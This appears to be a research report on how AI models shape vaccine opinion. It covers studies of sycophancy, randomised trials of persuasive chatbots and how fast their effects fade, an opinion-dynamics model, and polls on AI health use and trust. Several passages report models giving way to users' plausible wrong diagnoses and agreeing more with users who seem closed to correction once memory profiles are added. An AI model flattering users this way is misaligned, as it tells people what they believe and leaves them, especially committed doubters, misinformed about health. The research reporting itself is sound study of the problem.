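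The models were more likely to adopt an error that was closer to the truth. When the patient suggested a plausible alternative, the models adopted it 32% of the time; Claude Sonnet 5 did so 11% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 16%. When the patient named an invented disease, those two rates fell to 0% and 3%, although Gemma 3 27B still accepted half of the invented diseases. Manoranjan and colleagues chose Sonnet 5 and Luna because they are the free models that most people would use, so scores from flagship models may overstate the quality of the answers that the public gets.

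A diagnosis is usually less certain than the safety of the MMR vaccine, so an assistant has more reason to reconsider it. But the pattern suggests that assistants are most likely to give way to a persistent parent when the parent's claim is plausible. "My daughter reacted badly to her last jab, so she should skip the next one" is occasionally right, which makes it more like the plausible alternative, while "Vaccines contain microchips" is like the invented disease.

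### What the assistant remembers

Memory affects the spread because it can make a passing difference last. A sceptical question would otherwise affect only one answer, but an assistant with memory may recall the user's doubts each time vaccines come up, which would raise τ from days to years.

Users of the same product get different answers to identical questions. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts. They compared the results with repeated answers from the underlying models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without user history. In response to a request for company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93% of answers from the model without history, but in 35% of answers from people's own accounts.

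Factual answers varied too. On one medical question with four options, different users' accounts received all four answers. Wang and colleagues had picked questions that the models did not always answer the same way, so this exaggerates how often factual answers differ between users. The study also does not show whether answers shifted towards each user's views, so in the linear model's terms it is evidence of variance in the answers (v) but not of mirroring (s).

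Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, looked for mirroring directly. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their everyday questions, about 90 each. Jain and colleagues then gave several models either the full chat history or a short memory profile made from it, and asked for advice on ten disputes in which the person asking had behaved badly. The memory profile made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 percentage points more likely to find no fault with the user. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 did not change significantly.

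A second part of the study, on political issues, is closer to the vaccine case than the part on flattery about quarrels. The students rated how well the model's explanations of political issues matched their own views. The chat history made no significant difference on average. The match improved only when the model could infer the student's politics from the history, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. An assistant would likewise need some clue to a user's opinion of vaccines before it could mirror that opinion. A few questions about "natural immunity" might be enough, and in the United States the user's politics might be too.

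In a larger test in October 2026, Meta researchers Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026) wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each making a claim that a model ought to question or correct. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

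The user's attitude to disagreement mattered more than the profile. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to correction, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it. If this applies to vaccines, committed deniers get the weakest corrections. The average of s across all users would then understate the problem, because the models would most strongly mirror the people whose views would have to change most for the spread to shrink. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the profile experiment as a stress test, and real memories are patchier than their invented profiles.

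An assistant can tailor its answer to a user without mirroring the user's views. When the researchers in Laily's study gave their age as 22, Claude recommended the three-dose schedule for that age and ChatGPT added a section on whether 22 was too late, while DeepSeek gave a general answer about the age at which vaccination starts. An assistant can also express sympathy for distrust without endorsing it. DeepSeek called it understandable that some people might feel they had been lied to about the vaccine's safety, but none of its answers opposed vaccination. Such differences can make the wording less uniform without moving anyone away from the experts' position.

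### What people really ask

All of these tests depend on researchers' ideas of how people talk to assistants. The questions in vaccine studies are often tidier than real ones. For example, Can Güvercin and colleagues took their questions from the question-and-answer pages of bodies such as the World Health Organization and the CDC, and kept the 20 they considered most relevant. Official pages like these contain few false assumptions and no angry follow-ups.

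The best record of real questions comes from *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, a trial of an HPV vaccine chatbot among parents of middle-school girls. Public health experts sorted all 16,950 of the parents' questions by topic. Safety and side effects were the most common topic, at 24% of questions, and 89% of the parents who used the chatbot asked about it at least once. Age and eligibility came next, at 13%. The typical parent asked 12 questions, and a typical session lasted about three minutes.

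Many of these questions have a standard answer, and a question about the right age for a dose contains little opinion for an assistant to mirror, so the answers are more likely to be uniform. But parents who join a vaccine trial and know they are talking to a vaccine chatbot may be less suspicious than someone using ChatGPT. A count of topics also does not show how many questions contained a false assumption.

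No published study appears to have collected vaccine questions from ordinary conversations with the big assistants and checked whether the answers varied with the users' opinions. Researchers could do this by using volunteers' chat logs to place each user's opinion and each answer on the scale from −1 to +1. The slope of the answers against the opinions would estimate s for vaccines directly, and tracking the remaining variation over several months would give v and τ.

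### Personalised feeds and echo chambers

Personalisation has a worse reputation on social media, where it may sort people into echo chambers, groups that hear mostly from their own side. *Modeling communication asymmetry and content personalization in online social networks* (Galante, Vassio and colleagues, 2023) shows how this could happen. In its model, influencers with fixed opinions publish posts, and a platform decides who sees each one. A user is more likely to see a post if the influencer is popular or has a similar opinion to the user's.

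Users who see a post and like it update their opinion to a weighted average of the influencer's opinion, their own current one and the one they started with. Each like makes the influencer more popular, which increases the reach of later posts. The model measures opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. With strong personalisation and two equally popular influencers, a post reaches 92% of users whose opinion is 0.2 away from the influencer's, but only 28% of those whose opinion is 0.8 away.

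Galante and colleagues placed two equally active influencers at opposite ends of the scale and gave most users moderate opinions. With weak personalisation, everybody saw both sides, the pulls nearly cancelled and opinions barely changed. With strong personalisation, users split into two echo chambers, largely according to their starting opinions. One influencer would eventually have won, but only after a very long time. When the two influencers specialised in different topics, strong personalisation usually let one of them take over. One won five of ten runs, the other won three, and two had not finished.

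Strong personalisation also favoured influencers who posted more. At the strongest setting, an influencer who wrote less than about 35% of the posts disappeared from view. Galante and colleagues present the model as a way to study what kinds of behaviour can arise, and do not claim that it predicts numbers.

Only part of this applies to assistants. The platform in the model chooses which of several opposed speakers a user hears, whereas a mirroring assistant is one speaker who softens the message. Softening cannot create two camps in the linear model. Even complete mirroring only returns the spread to 1.0, its value without the assistant. The assistant could push people further apart only by giving users answers more extreme than their own opinions, or by giving different groups opposite answers.

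The second possibility is closer to a personalised feed. An assistant that searches the web could pick sources to suit each user, citing medical societies to supporters and anti-vaccine sites to sceptics. Suppose half of the population always got answers at +1 and the other half at −1. In the linear model, people would form two camps, around 0.75 and −0.75. The spread would be 0.90, slightly lower than without any assistant, because opinions within each camp would be close together. The spread could therefore fall even if the public had split in two. The convinced believers in the Pfizer study did not get answers of this kind.

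## How far a conversation moves vaccine views, and for how long

An assistant that gives everyone the same answer still has little influence if its answers change few minds, or change them for only a week. Several randomised trials show how large the changes are and how quickly they fade, although most tested chatbots instructed to persuade.

### Three minutes about the HPV vaccine

*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that bears most directly on vaccines. It ran in March and April 2025 with 1,297 parents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Each had a child who was old enough for the HPV vaccine but, as far as the parent knew, had not had it. The vaccine prevents most cancers caused by the human papillomavirus. On average, the parents rated their chance of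 having the child vaccinated within a year at 27 out of 100.

About a week later, Sehgal and colleagues randomly split the parents into four groups. One group got no message. Another spent at least three minutes reading material from its own country's health authorities. The other two talked for at least three minutes to a chatbot running on GPT-4o, which wrote in its usual style for one group and in messages of no more than three sentences for the other. The researchers instructed both versions of the chatbot to persuade and gave them the parent's main reason for not vaccinating.

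The table shows how many points higher each group's intention was than that of the parents who got no message. The differences marked with an asterisk could be due to chance.

| Group | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government material | 13.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 12.1 | 3.3* | 3.7* |
| Chatbot, short messages | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.0* |

The immediate effects, expressed as Cohen's d (the difference divided by a standard deviation), were 0.53 for the government material, 0.48 for the usual-style chatbot and 0.33 for the one with short messages. Sehgal and colleagues divided by about 25 points, the standard deviation left after adjusting for each parent's starting intention. Dividing by the unadjusted standard deviation would make the effects about a quarter smaller.

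In the trial, a few pages of official text did at least as well as a chatbot that knew the parent's main worry. The text clearly beat the chatbot with short messages at first, and it was the only one of the three with a detectable effect at 45 days. But the differences between the text and the chatbots at 45 days could be due to chance, so the trial does not show that the effect of reading lasts longer than the effect of talking to a chatbot.

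Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the chatbots' effects did not persist, but their estimates are less conclusive. About a third of the initial effect may have remained, and the plausible range for the usual-style chatbot ran from just below zero to 7.5 points.

The chatbots did not change parents' intentions about flu and Covid-19 vaccines or their general hesitancy about vaccines, and no group reported significantly more HPV vaccinations. A parent who becomes 12 points more likely to accept one vaccine may therefore not have moved at all on the opinion scale, x, which covers vaccination as a whole.

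More parents also dropped out of the two chatbot groups. Of those who opened the survey, 39 and 33 in these groups left before answering the main question, compared with 11 in the group that got no message and 9 in the group that got the government material. If the most irritated parents left, the chatbots looked better than they were, although the results held when Sehgal and colleagues adjusted for the missing answers.

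### Two weeks in China, five weeks in Hong Kong

Longer access produced a stronger result in China. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, the trial whose question log appeared earlier, parents of girls aged 12 to 15 could use a GPT-4 chatbot for two weeks. The chatbot drew its answers from a database that public health experts had checked. By the end, 7.1% of the 1,294 parents with access had booked or obtained the vaccine for their daughters, compared with 1.8% of the 1,377 without access.

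Most of that difference came from bookings. Among parents with the chatbot, 5.8% had an appointment and 1.3% had a vaccinated daughter, compared with 1.7% and 0.1% of the other parents. Families had to pay for the vaccine themselves, and the version most of them wanted was so scarce that they could wait six months or more after booking.

*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* reports no significant difference between parents with and without the chatbot in willingness to vaccinate or confidence in the vaccine. The chatbot did change knowledge, by 0.7 points out of 10, and the share of parents who asked a health professional about the vaccine, which was 49% with the chatbot and 18% without. About seven in ten parents were already willing to vaccinate, and the chatbot seems to have prompted such parents to act. That is valuable for public health, but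 a model of opinion would show almost no change.

A trial in Hong Kong used a gentler method, motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor draws out a person's own reasons for changing instead of arguing. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, gave 91 adults five weekly online lessons about Covid-19 vaccines, each followed by a chat in this style. Another 86 adults got weekly links to government websites and the same quizzes.

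The programme had no significant effect on vaccine hesitancy, its main target. Readiness to have a vaccine, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 2.7 to 4.5 in the group with the chatbot and from 2.4 to 3.1 in the group without it (d = 0.52). The difference between the groups was no longer significant at three months, and by six months it had shrunk to 0.2 points.

Several problems limit what this trial can show. Li and colleagues removed the "30% top outliers" from the analysis, which is a lot of data to discard, though they report that a second analysis supported the findings. The chatbot followed structured dialogues and was much more limited than today's assistants. Nearly four in five participants had already had three doses, many presumably because a government or employer required them, so it is unclear what being ready for another dose meant to them.

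Much of the disagreement between the three trials comes from their different comparison groups and outcome measures. In the Chinese trial, parents without a chatbot got only the usual local publicity, while the other two trials compared chatbots with official information. In Sehgal and colleagues' trial, the chatbots also looked effective when compared with nothing. For the influencer model, the right comparison depends on what people would do without an assistant. If they would have read an official website, the assistant adds little to the total pull towards the experts.

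Length of access and reminders also matter. The Chinese parents got the link to the chatbot again every four days, and these reminders alone may have kept the vaccine on their minds. Booking an appointment, stating an intention and feeling less hesitant are different outcomes, and only the last is close to x. Neither Sehgal and colleagues nor Li and colleagues found an effect on hesitancy.

### How quickly persuasion fades

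Trials of conversations about vaccines are few and mostly small, so the best evidence on how much a conversation changes views, and for how long, comes from other subjects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a British experiment in which 76,977 people discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a set position. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. Models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

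These figures are close to those in the HPV trial, despite the different subject. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, which may help explain why a chatbot given a parent's main worry did no better than a leaflet.

The longest follow-up so far comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, on British policy questions. In September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, they asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again. The models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

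Changes in conspiracy beliefs appear to last longer than changes in the intention to vaccinate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the specific evidence each person gave. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still present two months later. The exact figures need some caution, since Costello and colleagues have posted a "correction archive" of the data. The difference may arise because a conspiracy theory rests on factual claims, and someone who has seen a claim disproved may not return to it, whereas the other demands on a parent's time can weaken an intention to vaccinate. If so, correcting a vaccine myth could have a longer-lasting effect than raising the intention to vaccinate.

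A half-life is the time an effect takes to shrink by half. The next table shows the half-life that each follow-up would imply if the effect faded at a constant rate.

| Follow-up | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues, usual-style chatbot | 15 days | 27% | 8 days |
| Sehgal and colleagues, usual-style chatbot | 45 days | 31% | 26 days |
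| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% | 20–24 days |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | about 10 months | 14% | 110 days |

The half-life in the last column gets longer the later researchers measured the effect, whereas a constant rate of fading would keep it roughly the same. Most of the effect therefore seems to disappear within days, and the rest seems to fade over many months. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in subject and participants, but the same pattern appears within the HPV trial, where all three groups lost at least half of their gain by day 15 and little or nothing more by day 45.

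### When nobody tells the assistant to persuade

When a parent asks ChatGPT about a rash after the MMR jab, the model has no instructions to change anyone's mind. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how much such instructions matter. They had 1,523 Americans discuss gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, for three minutes each, with models that leaned one way or the other on the subject. They instructed some models to argue for their side and others only to stay on topic.

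Models left to behave naturally had no detectable effect (−0.2 percentage points). Telling the models to argue raised the effect by 10.6 points. Aldahoul and colleagues had decided in advance how large an effect would matter, and their experiment was large enough to rule out a natural effect of that size.

Other experiments with ordinary assistants have had mixed results on whether the assistants change people's opinions. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that a standard chatbot changed people's ratings by a statistically insignificant 0.12 points, while the chatbot's own stated position moved by 1.2. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, reports that opinions shifted even when the model had no instructions to persuade.

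In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) also found that people's views moved. They asked 4,088 Americans to discuss policy proposals with one of six widely used models for about ten minutes, and 44% said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views. This need not contradict Aldahoul and colleagues, who counted only movement towards the side a model leaned to. A balanced conversation can move one person left and another right, and the two shifts cancel in the average.

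The null result for gun control may not carry over to vaccine safety. Without instructions to persuade, a model tends to present both sides of a contested policy. But in the tests described earlier, the leading assistants firmly refuted the claim that vaccines cause autism, citing facts and evidence, even though nobody had told them to persuade. Their answers resemble the fact-heavy arguments that worked best in the British experiment. An ordinary assistant's effect on vaccine views is therefore probably between zero and the roughly ten points of a chatbot built to persuade.

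The effect is likely to be towards the lower end, because everyday questions get shorter answers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the models' advantage came from the number of factual claims they made, about 37 per conversation. When they limited a model to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims and its effect fell by 4.2 points. Their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so a parent who asks one question and reads two paragraphs would see far fewer claims.

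### From one conversation to a standing effect

In the influencer model a source pulls on people all the time, whereas the trials measure a single push that wears off. To compare them, suppose that each conversation shifts a person by e points, that the shift has a half-life of h, and that the person has f such conversations per unit of time. Adding up one conversation's effect over all the time it lasts gives e·h/ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.69. Multiplying by f gives the average displacement, meaning how far the person is on average from where they would otherwise have been:

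average displacement = e · f · h / ln 2

A 10-point shift with a half-life of 14 days has the same total effect over time as a 10-point shift that lasts 20 days and then vanishes. One conversation a year therefore shifts a person's view by about 0.6 points, averaged over the year, and one a month shifts it by 6.6 points.

These inputs are illustrative, and the formula assumes that the effects of separate conversations add up. The table shows how much the answer depends on the inputs. Its third row uses rounded figures from the HPV trial's 45-day follow-up. The fourth replaces the single half-life with a part that fades fast and a part that fades slowly, chosen to match the shares of the effect that remained in the follow-ups above.

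| Effect of one conversation | One a year | One a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points, half-life 14 days | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| 2 points, half-life 14 days | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 12 points, half-life 26 days | 1.2 | 15 |
| 10 points, of which 6 have a half-life of 5 days and 4 a half-life of 200 days | 3.3 | 39 |

The slowly fading part of the effect is smaller at first, but it accounts for nearly all of the total because it lasts so long. If the same pattern that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in politics holds for vaccines, assuming a half-life of 14 days understates the standing effect about sixfold.

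The 39 points cannot be taken literally, because somebody who starts at 80 has only 20 points left to gain, and a second explanation of why the MMR vaccine is safe contains less new information than the first. A more realistic assumption is that each conversation closes a seventh of the remaining gap, which is 10 points for a person who starts 70 points away from the assistant's position. The monthly figure in the last row then falls from 39 to about 25, and the yearly figure hardly changes.

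In the influencer model, adding an assistant with a strength of 0.5 raised the average opinion by 0.27, or about 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A person would need roughly two persuasive conversations about vaccines a month to move that far if the effect has a half-life of 14 days, but only four or five a year with the slow tail. Uncertainty about how long the effect lasts therefore matters more than uncertainty about how persuasive the assistant is at first.

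The fading also gives a rough way to convert the model's time units into weeks and check its predicted timing. In the default case, someone displaced slightly from the experts' side returns at a rate of about 0.6 per unit, a half-life of 1.2 units. If the same process causes the fading in the trials, which has a half-life of two to four weeks, one unit lasts roughly two to three and a half weeks. The shift in the conflict case would then be half complete within about three to six months. American opinion has moved far less than that since the government changed its position. Either the model is wrong about how freely people change camps, or the fading comes more from forgetting than from other sources pulling people back. The second seems likelier, because the first part of the effect fades so quickly.

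### Whether the spread narrows

All these effects are averages. As in the earlier example of five people, an equal shift for everyone leaves the spread unchanged, because nobody's distance from the average changes. The spread narrows only if the people furthest from the assistant's position move most.

Even that is not quite enough, because people with the same starting view respond differently. Let S be the spread without any conversations. Let q be the amount by which the shift shrinks for each extra point of initial support, and let r be the standard deviation of the differences in response that starting views do not explain. If the relationship is a straight line, then:

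new spread² = (1 − q)² · S² + r²

Suppose the spread S is 30 and q is 0.1, so that a person at 0 moves up by 15 points, one at 50 by 10 and one at 100 by 5. If everyone follows this pattern exactly, the spread falls to 27. If individual responses vary around it by 13 points, the spread stays at 30, and if they vary by 20 points, it rises to nearly 34. So if a few people change their views a lot and most don't move, the spread can widen even when sceptics move most on average.

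Researchers rarely report how much opinions vary after treatment. Hewitt and colleagues did, and found that on a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of opinions rose by 0.11 on general political questions and by 0.10 on questions about AI chatbots. The difference from a control group that had chatted about travel was not quite significant (p = 0.07), so the safest reading is that the conversations did not make people's opinions more alike. In earlier events where citizens discussed the same proposals with one another and with experts, the standard deviation had fallen by 0.13.

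People can also move in the same direction without converging. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 Americans write advice on personal dilemmas. Three quarters of them first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The conversations shifted people's priorities towards personal goals and away from social ones, whichever assistant they used. But the researchers detected no convergence in the direction of people's values or in the advice they wrote. The shift had largely disappeared by the next task.

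The HPV trial's results can be used to estimate how persuasion changed the spread of parents' intentions, although Sehgal and colleagues did not analyse this. They report each group's average intention after the conversations with its margin of error, from which we calculated the standard deviation. It was about 34 points among parents who got no message, 43 with the usual-style chatbot, and 42 with either the short-message chatbot or the government material. Before the trial it had been between 33 and 37 in all four groups. So both chatbots and the government material widened the spread among these parents by about a quarter.

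The most likely reason is that some parents moved a long way and many did not move at all. For example, the figures for the usual-style chatbot would fit if one parent in five had raised their intention by 67 points and the rest had not changed. Sehgal and colleagues compared parents on 13 characteristics, such as politics, religion and trust in AI, and found no group that responded more than others. The 13 did not include starting intention, which matters most for the spread.

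The parents in the trial were all reluctant, however, so a change that makes them less alike can still bring some of them closer to the rest of the public. Sehgal and colleagues note that about 60% of American adolescents have had the vaccine. If we assume, crudely, that the parents of those adolescents all score 100 and that the remaining 40% resemble the parents in the trial, the spread across all parents is about 42 points without the chatbot and 40 immediately after it. The chatbot therefore makes the reluctant parents much less alike but, under these assumptions, makes parents as a whole slightly more alike for as long as the effect lasts.

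Two of the studies on other subjects suggest that people far from an assistant's position can move a good deal. Costello and colleagues worked only with believers, whose views were by definition far from the evidence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human. Models outperformed human persuaders by 8.7 points among people who initially agreed less with the policy and by 3.7 points among those who agreed more, though the second group had less room to move.

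This counts against one assumption in the influencer model, that a source hardly affects people whose views are far from its own. But it does so only for people who agree to have the conversation, and participants in these studies were paid to. It also doesn't show how much narrowing would last. The average effect after ten months was 1.9 points, so even if the people with the most distant views had moved most, the spread of views would by then have changed very little, unless those people kept having such conversations.

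## Who consults an assistant about health, and who believes it

Outside such experiments, people decide for themselves whether to ask an assistant about their health and whether to believe the answer. An assistant can directly change the views only of people who ask it and believe the answer.

### How many people ask

The share of Americans who ask AI about their health has grown quickly. KFF asked American adults how often they use AI tools or chatbots for health information and advice in June 2024 and again in May 2026.

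| Use of AI for health | June 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 6% | 7% |
| At least once a week | 7% | 13% |
| At least once a month | 4% | 9% |
| Occasionally | 19% | 31% |
| Never | 63% | 41% |

The share who use AI for health at least weekly rose from 13% to 20%. Daily use hardly changed, so most of the growth came from people who use it less often than daily. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, similarly reports the biggest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over.

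Other polls give lower totals than the 59% in KFF's May 2026 poll who use AI for health. In KFF's March 2026 poll, 32% of adults had used AI in the past year for advice about their physical or mental health. Yam reports that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, such as understanding lab results. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of those surveyed in October 2025 got health information from chatbots at least rarely. Yet Verasight's *Nearly half of Americans didn't use any AI health tools* had already put past-year use at 52% in June 2025.

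Most of the disagreement between polls is over how many people ask rarely. About half of the users in KFF's May poll chose "occasionally", and only 29% of adults used AI for health at least monthly. In Verasight's poll, 21% of respondents had asked only once or twice and 31% had asked more often, for a total of 52%. People are probably more likely to remember and count a single question when the scale has an option for rare use. The name of the technology matters much less. Verasight asked another random half of the sample about a "large language model" instead of an "artificial intelligence tool", and 49% had used one (*Half of Americans didn't turn to large language models for health questions*). So about three in ten Americans ask regularly, and another two or three in ten ask rarely.

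The 59% may overstate how many people consult an assistant such as ChatGPT. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which only 49% of adults had ever used a chatbot for any purpose. KFF's question covered "AI tools" as well, so some people may have counted the AI summaries that appear above search results. Those summaries could also influence opinion, and they reach people who did not choose to consult an AI. In KFF's March poll, 68% of adults had used a search engine for health information in the past year.

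These surveys are all American. Worldwide, more than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health information, according to OpenAI figures cited by KFF, but this global count does not show what share of any one country's population does so.

Even regular users have other sources. YouGov found that only 8% of Americans turn to AI first for health guidance, while 24% start with a search engine and 22% with a health professional. In KFF's March poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice followed up with a doctor. For them, the assistant adds to the doctor's influence instead of replacing it. The other 42% may have used AI in place of a doctor's advice or had a question that didn't need a doctor. Some users had little choice, since about one in five gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for asking AI.

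### Confidence and trust

KFF also asked in May 2026 how confident people were that they could tell true health information from false. For information from AI, 56% were confident and 44% were not. The confident share was 80% for information from a doctor, 77% for family and friends, and 61% for social media. KFF's 2024 poll, which asked about information from chatbots in general, not only about health, found that 56% were *not* confident, and some summaries give that figure instead.

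This question measures people's confidence in their own judgement, which is different from trust in the source. Someone who thinks chatbots are often wrong could still be very confident of spotting the errors. More people feel able to judge health information from social media than from AI, yet Pasquini and colleagues found that only 7% of those who get health information from social media consider it extremely or very accurate. The figure was 18% for chatbots and 65% for health care providers.

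In a March KFF poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of people who had not. Weighted by group size, these figures suggest that about 33% of all adults trust it that much. In 2024, KFF found that 29% trusted chatbots on health. Monthly use has nearly doubled since then, but public trust has risen little, if at all.

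Trust in many other sources differs by party. Among people who use each source, 75% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans told Pasquini and colleagues that information from health care providers was highly accurate. Democrats also gave higher ratings to health websites, government agencies and news organisations. Pasquini and colleagues did not list chatbots among the sources with a partisan gap. If both parties trust chatbots about equally, an assistant could have an advantage over other sources that take the same position, because Republicans are more likely than Democrats to hold mixed and uncertain beliefs about vaccine myths (44% against 18%, according to KFF). But both parties may have little trust in chatbots.

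None of these polls reports trust in AI separately for people who doubt vaccines and people who don't, though that comparison would be most useful for understanding how vaccine opinion spreads.

### Trusting the message or the messenger

In Cicala and colleagues' model, whether someone heeds a source depends on the distance between their opinions, so nobody is permanently unreachable. A committed denier who ignores an assistant with an opinion of +1 would begin to respond if either opinion moved close enough to the other.

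People may instead judge a source by who or what it is. A woman who dislikes AI companies might never ask ChatGPT about vaccines, whether her opinion is −0.8 or 0.8, and no change in ChatGPT's answers would affect her. In the model, the assistant would have a strength of zero for her and a positive one for other people. Consistent with this, Yam reports that 60% of people who are more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI use chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who are more concerned than excited.

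Evidence about other sources suggests that both kinds of trust exist. About six in ten Republicans trust Kennedy for health information, according to KFF, compared with three in ten or fewer Democrats and independents. Shared opinions or party loyalty could explain that. Parents who support Kennedy's Make America Healthy Again movement offer a better test, because they are less likely than other parents to be confident that many routine vaccines are safe. If people trusted only those who agreed with them, many of these parents would trust Kennedy on vaccines more than their child's doctor. A slim majority trust Kennedy, but a larger share trust the paediatrician. Knowing and liking a doctor seems to increase trust even when opinions differ.

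The CDC's loss of trust among Democrats is harder to interpret. It happened as the agency moved away from the medical consensus, which fits the model, but the agency's political leadership had also changed. Democrats may have been reacting to the new message, to Kennedy, or to both.

The gap between users' and non-users' trust in AI also has two possible causes. Distrust may keep people from trying an assistant, or using one may build trust. Either way, some people who avoid AI later start using it. The share who never use it for health fell by 22 points in two years, so at least a third of those who never used it in 2024 have probably started.

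### If some people never listen

To find out how much a group of permanent non-listeners would matter, we divided the population in two. One group responds to the assistant and the other never does, whatever its answers are. The assistant has the same settings as in the full-reach case: a position of +1, a width of 1 and a strength of 0.5. People who respond end up with an average opinion of 0.89 and a spread of 0.38, as they did there. Everyone else keeps the default average of 0.62 and spread of 0.72. If f is the share who respond, the earlier formula for the spread across two camps gives:

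spread² = f · 0.38² + (1 − f) · 0.72² + f(1 − f) · (0.89 − 0.62)²

When f is 0.59, the three terms are about 0.085, 0.213 and 0.018, and the spread is 0.56.

| Who responds to the assistant | Share below 0 | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| The 20% who use AI for health weekly | 13% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| The 29% who use it monthly | 12% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| The 59% who ever use it | 8% | 0.78 | 0.56 |
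| Everyone | 2% | 0.89 | 0.38 |

If everyone who ever uses AI for health responds, the spread falls slightly less than half as much as it would with full reach. In that case, about 85% of the people still below zero never use AI for health. If only weekly users respond, the spread falls about a seventh as much.

An assistant narrows opinion more when the same total influence is spread evenly across the population. A strength of 0.1 for everyone leaves 11% of people below zero and a spread of 0.63, compared with 13% and 0.67 for a strength of 0.5 for a fifth of people. Extra strength has diminishing returns because an assistant that has already persuaded most of a group's deniers has few left to persuade.

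These calculations assume that nobody moves between the two groups, and that both groups respond in the same way to the experts and the deniers. They also leave out conversation, so users never pass on what they learn.

The least realistic assumption is that everyone who uses AI for health responds with a strength of 0.5. By the earlier estimate, a shift of that size would take at least four or five persuasive conversations about vaccines a year, even if part of the effect fades slowly. Someone who asks one health question a week would have that many if about one question in twelve concerned vaccines, but someone who asks "occasionally" almost certainly wouldn't.

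A version in which the assistant's influence varies with use is more plausible. Suppose its strength is 0.5 for weekly users, 0.25 for people who use AI for health monthly, and 0.1 for occasional users. About 11% of people then end up below zero, and the spread is about 0.63. Even this overstates the assistant's influence if most weekly users never ask about vaccines.

The prediction also depends on who ignores the assistant. If everyone below zero were among the 41% who never use AI for health, the assistant would reach no deniers, so the share below zero would stay at 16% and the spread would hardly change. However, people who doubt vaccines do not seem to avoid AI, which favors the prediction.

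### Why AI users are more likely to believe a vaccine myth

In May 2026, KFF found that 35% of adults who used AI for health at least weekly thought it was definitely or probably true that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of adults who never used AI for health. Weekly users were also more likely to believe a myth about mRNA vaccines. The link between AI use and belief in such myths remained after KFF controlled for factors such as age, race and ethnicity, education and political party.

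Combining these figures with KFF's figures on AI use, we calculated that about 68% of people who lean towards believing the autism claim use AI for health at least occasionally, compared with 56% of everyone else. This looks bad for assistants, but it also means that they already reach many of the people whose views would have to change, though those people are not necessarily asking about vaccines.

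Doubts about vaccines may lead people to consult an assistant. A mother who half believes that the MMR vaccine causes autism has more reason to ask one than a mother who has never worried about it. KFF found that people who use AI for health were somewhat more likely than those who never do to hold mixed and uncertain beliefs about vaccine myths, which fits this explanation.

Having children may contribute too. Parents have more reason to ask about childhood vaccines, and 36% of them lean towards believing the autism claim, compared with about 22% of other adults (our calculation from KFF's figures). KFF does not list parenthood among its controls.

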